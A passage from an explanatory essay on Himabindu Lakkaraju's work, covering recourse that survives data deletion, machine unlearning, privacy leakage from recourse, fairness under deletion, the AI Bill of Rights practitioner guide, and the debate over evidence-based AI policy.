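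The published paper also reports the harsher kind of test, in which deletions are chosen to invalidate as many recourses as possible. With logistic regression, ROCERF kept 100% validity on all three datasets as long as the deletions stayed within the 0.5% it was set to withstand. This directly answers the 2022 result. The theorem does not cover these tests, because its proof needs a positive margin and the researchers set the margin, m, to zero.

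The results for neural networks are weaker. The cost of ROCERF's advice was two to four times that of SCFE's. On COMPAS its cost was 3.07, against 1.09 for ROAR, although its advice also stayed valid after deletion clearly more often. On Adult the two methods were about equal in cost and validity. The German Credit result is hard to interpret, since the test set contained only 27 refused applicants and every method reached 100% validity after larger deletions, perhaps because the network had changed so much.

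A second theorem covers nonlinear models, but Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju concede that its assumptions are strong for neural networks. In the tests, they also applied ROCERF to a simplified local copy of each network. They built these copies with LIME, a tool that Lakkaraju and others had shown could be fooled. These limits give a bank that wants its advice to last another reason to use a simple model.

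### Who should pay for the margin?

Banks also retrain models for reasons other than deletion, and *ElliCE* (2026) mentions routine updates and new regulatory requirements. It looks for recourse that works across the many different models that fit the same data almost equally well. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that ROAR can make advice substantially harder to follow. It offers an algorithm that provably finds the robust recourse that takes the least effort, for a family of models that includes logistic regression, given a limit on how far the parameters can move.

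*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects to the assumption, made in much of this research, that the developer may switch to any model in a given range while "the entire burden of validity is on the individual". In the invented example, the applicant has to earn another $800 because other people might delete their own data.

The bank could bear this cost instead. It could honour its advice for, say, six months, approving anyone who had met the stated condition regardless of the new model's decision. It would make some loans that the new model would refuse, but the old model would have approved them a few months earlier, so the losses would probably be modest. The bank would need to keep a record of what it told the applicant, but it wouldn't need anything from the customers who had left. If several new models were equally accurate, it could also choose one that still approves the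 people who followed its advice.

### Does erasure law reach the model?

The conflict arises only if a deletion request requires the bank to change its model. Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention trained models. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that it could be illegal to keep using a model that relies on deleted data.

*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that anonymising personal data satisfies the right to be forgotten, because anonymous data is no longer personal, and that the law does not require anyone to remove the data's influence from a model. If this is right, the bank could leave its model unchanged and its January advice would remain valid. The argument is convincing for a row in a database but harder to apply to a model, because the bank would have to show that nobody could recover personal information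 from it.

If the law does reach the model, the bank can retrain from scratch after each request or use machine unlearning, which tries to get the same result with less computing. A common formal standard is that for any set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

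Recent work gives companies little assurance that they can meet such a standard. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods do not fit the original definition of unlearning. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, the accuracy and certifiability of most methods "remain poorly understood", and most of the theory covers only fairly simple models.

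Even perfect retraining may not be safe. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, any method that meets a certain definition of unlearning, as perfect retraining does, would let an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct almost all the training data. A company could therefore carry out every deletion correctly and still expose the data of people who didn't request deletion.

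### Recourse can reveal who was in the data

Lakkaraju also co-wrote *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024), a guide that discusses conflicts between legal principles more generally. Her working paper with Hamilton on incompatible guidelines does not seem to have appeared by December 2026.

One of these conflicts is between recourse and privacy. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, showed that an attacker can sometimes use a single piece of recourse to work out whether someone's record was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's approval line away from its training records, so a refused person in the data may need a larger change than a similar person outside it. In the simplest attack, the attacker measures the distance from the person's record, x, to the changed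 record, x′, and guesses that the person was in the data if the distance exceeds a threshold. In a stronger version, the attacker first trains models on similar data to learn which distances are normal for people outside the training data.

On the Heloc credit data, the best attack identified 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it, about five times better than guessing. The attack used advice generated by C-CHVAE, and the researchers had to reverse the rule to get this result, treating a short distance as the sign of membership. On Adult and a dataset of diabetic patients, the attacks did little better than chance. The abstract's claim of "significant privacy leakage" therefore holds clearly for only one of the three real datasets. But the attacks worked much better on artificial data with 150 inputs and a large network, a setup closer to a bank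 model with hundreds of inputs.

A known defence is differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record can affect the result much. If the recourse procedure meets this standard with strength ε, then

attacker's balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2

where balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on members and outsiders. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 55%, close to guessing, but at ε = 1 it is 82%. The noise can make the model less accurate and the recourse more expensive. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues suspect that it would also help recourse survive deletions, since no single record could move the model far. Later work continues to look for a workable balance. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) aims to provide recourse with less leakage, and *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* examines how post hoc explanation methods behave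 on models trained with differential privacy.

### Deletions can make a model less fair

If most deletion requests come from one group, the model has less data about that group and may treat its remaining members worse. Lakkaraju and her co-authors warn in *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma et al., 2023) that this could prompt more members to leave, making the problem worse.

Ordinary unlearning methods are hard to combine with fairness penalties. They depend on each record contributing a separate term to the training objective, so that a program can subtract that term when the record is deleted. But fairness penalties compare people across groups, so one person's record affects many terms. The researchers' method works out all the comparisons involving the deleted record, removes them in a single update, and adds noise to hide any remaining trace. It ran two to twenty times faster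 than retraining.

They tested it with logistic regression on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of US high-school students, using race to define the groups. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often the model gave a positive prediction to people with the same true outcome. The new method closely matched retraining with a fairness penalty and left smaller gaps than ordinary unlearning methods. Some of that advantage comes from the penalty itself, since the ordinary methods started from models trained without one.

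On the Adult dataset, however, ordinary unlearning of minority records reduced the gap, possibly because some of those records were outliers. The minority made up only 10% of the dataset, so deleting that share of the records from the minority alone removed the group completely. By then the results varied widely between runs, because the fairness penalty is calculated by comparing people from both groups.

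## What does Lakkaraju ask practitioners and policymakers to do?

Most research on explanation, fairness and privacy is in technical papers that a bank's compliance staff would struggle to use. In July 2024, Oesterling and colleagues published a guide to the Blueprint that was meant to make this research usable. Lakkaraju was the senior author, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, was a co-author. The guide is a working paper, and the team invites corrections.

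### A guide to the five principles

For each of the Blueprint's principles, the guide covers the available methods, what a company should report and what researchers still can't do.

| Principle | Methods offered | What to report | Research gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Design with the people affected; representative data; training against hostile or unfamiliar inputs; internal tests and outside audits | Who could be affected and how they contributed; known risks; where the data came from; test results | Collecting good data at scale; false statements by generative models; detecting AI-generated content |
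| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Choose a definition of fairness, measure it, then adjust the data, the training or the outputs | Demographics of the data; sensitive inputs; fairness scores; any corrections and the groups they protect | How much accuracy to give up for fairness; which of several equally accurate models is fairest |
| Data privacy | Clear consent; minimal collection; training without pooling personal data; differential privacy; machine unlearning | Kinds of data held; privacy methods and how much they leak; whether unlearning is exact or approximate | Privacy costs accuracy; unlearning has guarantees for only a few kinds of model; nobody fully understands why models repeat training data |
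| Notice and explanation | Inherently interpretable models, or post hoc explanations of complex ones | The explanation method; its validity; how sensitive any recourse is; changes to the system | Explanations are often unfaithful by an unstated amount; making them useful to lay readers |
| Human alternatives and fallback | Let users choose a human; have the system hand over cases it is unsure about | When users can ask; which part of the system the human replaces; the staff's training | How the offer of a human changes the way people use a system |

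The guide is most useful when it shows that applying a principle means choosing between different versions of it. In one example, a company is filling four management jobs from applicants spread evenly across four age groups. Demographic parity, which compares selection rates, means hiring one person from each group. But if half the qualified applicants belong to a single group, equality of opportunity means giving that group two of the jobs. The company can't do both, and Oesterling and colleagues leave the choice to the company, in consultation with the people affected.

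### Explaining a decision in practice

Because the Blueprint doesn't prescribe a method, a bank first has to decide what kind of model to use. Oesterling and colleagues repeat the usual warnings about post hoc explanations, but they also write that interpretable models "may not be as accurate" as complex ones, and a paragraph later they repeat the claim without the "may". Rudin's lending and bail examples suggest they should have kept it. A bank that accepted the unqualified claim would start with a black box, but it would do better to build both kinds of model from its own loan records and keep the complex one only if it was clearly more accurate.

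If the bank does use a complex model, it has to test the explanations. To test recourse, staff can change the applicant's data as the letter advises and rerun the model. To check feature importance, they can alter the top-ranked features and measure how much the output changes, though this is only an indirect check.

The guide also tells companies to report how sensitive recourse is. Its example is an applicant who should raise their income by $10,000 to $15,000, "not more or less". The upper limit looks odd, since lenders don't normally refuse people for earning too much. A complex model can do this by accident, perhaps because few people in its training data had such an unusual mix of circumstances. A bank that finds such a limit should fix the model, for instance by preventing the score from falling as income rises, instead of passing the limit on to the customer. The lower limit is more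 useful to the applicant, and the bank could add a safety margin to it, as ROCERF does.

Oesterling and colleagues want companies to tell the people affected when a system changes, particularly if the change alters their outcome or explanation. The applicant whom the bank told in January to earn $5,000 more would then learn in March that this was no longer enough. She would waste less time, though she still wouldn't get the loan. To notify her, the bank would have to keep the records of everyone it had refused and run them through the new model. This is hard to reconcile with the Blueprint's privacy principle, which limits companies to the data they strictly need.

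The guide recommends studies with real users before a company fully deploys a system, because even a faithful explanation may be useless. For example, a doctor learns nothing from an explanation that marks every pixel of an X-ray as relevant.

### Where the principles conflict

Several of the conflicts the guide lists involve fairness. A lender can't compare approval rates across ethnic groups without knowing each applicant's ethnicity, and collecting that information reduces privacy. Fairness can also conflict with simplicity, because making a model fairer often makes it more complex, while simpler rules may rely more on sensitive attributes. A lender limited to three inputs, for example, might find postcode too useful to leave out, even though it stands in for ethnicity.

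The list also includes three conflicts that Lakkaraju has studied with other colleagues: deletions can make a model less fair or invalidate past explanations, and explanations can leak training data.

Explanations may also discourage people from asking for human review. Oesterling and colleagues cite a nearly tenfold rise in trust, the same figure as in the bail study, but the law students in that study were not deciding whether to accept a decision about themselves. The effect on requests for review could be much smaller.

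The chapter on human alternatives describes another conflict, which is missing from the main list. Handing a system's uncertain cases to a person reduces errors, but recent research has found that it may also widen the gaps between groups.

The guide recommends testing systems for conflicts and publishing the results. Each system would have a standard report, kept up to date, on its purpose, training data, intended users and performance, including fairness and privacy scores. Templates already exist, such as model cards for models and datasheets for datasets. People could then compare systems and decide whether to use one, avoid it or ask for a human instead.

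This mostly discloses the conflicts without resolving them. Suppose a bank adds so much noise to protect its training data that applicants need an extra $2,000 of income to be sure of approval. Its report could give both the level of privacy and the $2,000, but the bank would already have decided how far to disadvantage applicants to protect other people's privacy. Someone choosing between two banks could use the report, but a defendant can't choose which risk-scoring tool the court uses.

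Disclosure still helps, because nobody can challenge a trade-off they don't know about. Better methods can also reduce some conflicts, as ROCERF does for simple models. For the conflicts that remain, someone with authority has to decide which principle takes priority. US lending law already does this in one case. It generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race but requires them to ask on home loan applications, and regulators use that data to look for discrimination. Oesterling and colleagues accept that standard reports would need regulation and enforcement, and the Blueprint provides neither.

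### Does written guidance change what developers produce?

Standard reports also depend on developers following written instructions and describing their own systems accurately. Two studies that Lakkaraju did not work on, by overlapping groups of researchers mainly at Carnegie Mellon and Yale, are relevant to whether developers do this.

The earlier paper, *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, appeared in 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues paired a sociology undergraduate with a computer science undergraduate for ten weeks, each with academic advisers. For seven of those weeks, the sociologist drafted a policy on explanations, and the computer scientist tried to comply with it for medical and lending models. She also looked for loopholes by building bad models whose explanations technically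 met the policy.

One early draft asked developers to indicate the "confidence" of each output, but the engineers couldn't tell whether this meant the model's own score, its accuracy or something else. Another limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which was too little space to explain anything. In the sixth week, the team realised that a policy should ask developers how they know that users understand an explanation, and that answering this often requires a study with people.

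By the end, both sides had agreed on several drafts, but not on a single policy they would widely recommend. The project shows that a mixed team can improve a policy in a couple of months. Because it had only one team and no control group, it can't show that the improved wording would change what other developers do. The researchers suggest treating their observations as hypotheses.

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*. They gave 194 graduate students, most with some data science experience, a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. The students had to write general documentation and an explanation of an individual diagnosis, a task of about eight hours.

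In the first experiment, 124 students received either one sentence from the Blueprint or the same sentence with a detailed list of requirements. Some versions also gave a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. Neither the detailed list nor the purpose made much difference. Students rarely named the organisation responsible for the system, although the Blueprint sentence included that requirement. One student explained a diagnosis by printing a list of importance scores for the top row of pixels.

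In the second experiment, the researchers gave another 70 students the detailed policy and graded them on compliance. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 20% of students reported which personal data the system had used. The share of patient explanations that required machine-learning expertise to understand fell only from 88% to 86%. Grading led more students to cover the wider medical setting, such as the system's limits and what a patient should do next.

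The students had no access to doctors or patients, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on patients. A company with designers and medical staff might do better. Still, this is the best evidence here of what the Blueprint's wording achieves by itself, which is very little.

The plan for standard reports also has a weakness. When Nahar and colleagues asked students in the first experiment to assess their own compliance, many claimed to have met requirements that they had plainly missed. Companies filling in their own reports could do the same, and they would have a commercial reason to. The outside audits that the guide recommends therefore matter more than the report template.

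The guide offers developers more than a policy alone because it names techniques, but the students already had techniques. Nearly all their explanations of individual diagnoses in the first experiment included an image with the important areas highlighted, often without instructions for reading it. They didn't know what a patient would want to be told, which the guide lists as an open research problem. For a team like theirs, the guide's most useful advice is probably to try explanations on real users.

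### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

Lakkaraju has also joined broader statements on AI policy. In September 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, she and 16 co-authors published a short essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if lawmakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They called for more research on risks, more transparency from developers and early-warning systems. They also proposed a plan matching possible developments, such as a new model capability or a proven harm, to policy responses. People could agree on such a plan even if they disagree about what AI will do.

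In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to release it. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests also spent years trying to delay regulation by calling for more research.

Their main argument depends on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

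They also find the essay's milestones too vague to act on. The first, a taxonomy of AI risks, arguably existed already. They object, too, that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Lakkaraju is not one of the five, but the critics' wider concern about industry money in academic research applies to her, as it does to many computer scientists. Her CV openly lists grants from Google, Amazon and JP Morgan.

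The criticism is somewhat harsh, because the essay applied its high standard only to highly committal policy and suggested that a registry of capable models might improve transparency. But Bommasani and colleagues gave regulators little to do while the evidence accumulated.

In July 2025 an enlarged group of 20, again including Lakkaraju, published a fuller version in the journal *Science*. They concede that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and give tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. Their solution is for policy to generate evidence as well as follow it. They recommend that policymakers:

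- encourage developers to test models before release, with help from outside testers;
- require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments;
- monitor the harm that AI systems cause after release;
- protect independent researchers, who now risk bans or legal action for probing a model's safeguards;
- strengthen defences elsewhere in society, such as ordinary cybersecurity, where the evidence supports it;
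- help scientists reach consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

This brings the two groups' proposals close together. Casper and colleagues also propose outside testing, disclosure and monitoring. The *Science* article declares several of its authors' business interests. The main remaining difference is that Casper and colleagues say the law can require pre-release risk assessments, while the larger group asks only for incentives.

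None of the six recommendations concerns an individual's right to explanation. They would help the public learn what risks a developer's model poses, but not why a bank refused someone a loan. The distinction between process and substance also applies to that right, since a duty to explain decisions is closer to a process rule, such as requiring nutrition labels, than to a ban. On that reasoning, the weakness of current explanation methods is a good reason to require companies to record which method they used and how it performed in tests. Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions is a substantive rule, so it needs stronger evidence.

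### Getting researchers and policymakers to talk

Lakkaraju makes more modest requests in the AI2050 interview. She says that policymakers and the researchers who audit models work too separately, and wants them to "sit down together and see what's feasible". She also wants academics to have more incentive to do this work. Academics can face other obstacles too. According to her CV, the US government selected her for its National AI Advisory Committee in 2022, but she couldn't serve because of her citizenship status.

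She has tried to create some of this contact herself. In 2023 she helped organise the *Regulatable ML* workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and she did so again in December 2024 with Jiaqi Ma, Oesterling and Bhalla. The organisers describe a "considerable gap" between research and regulation, and possible tensions between regulatory principles. The workshop ran again in December 2025, when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave an invited talk, *Technical safeguards from epistemically cautious AI* (2025).

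Academics can present papers at workshops, which gives them a little of the credit Lakkaraju has in mind. Workshops are less suited to working out what is feasible. In the ten-week project, Nahar and colleagues met twice a week and still needed three or four weeks to produce drafts that everyone found worth discussing. They recommend long collaborations over workshops and public consultations, and suggest grants or fellowships to pay academics for taking part.
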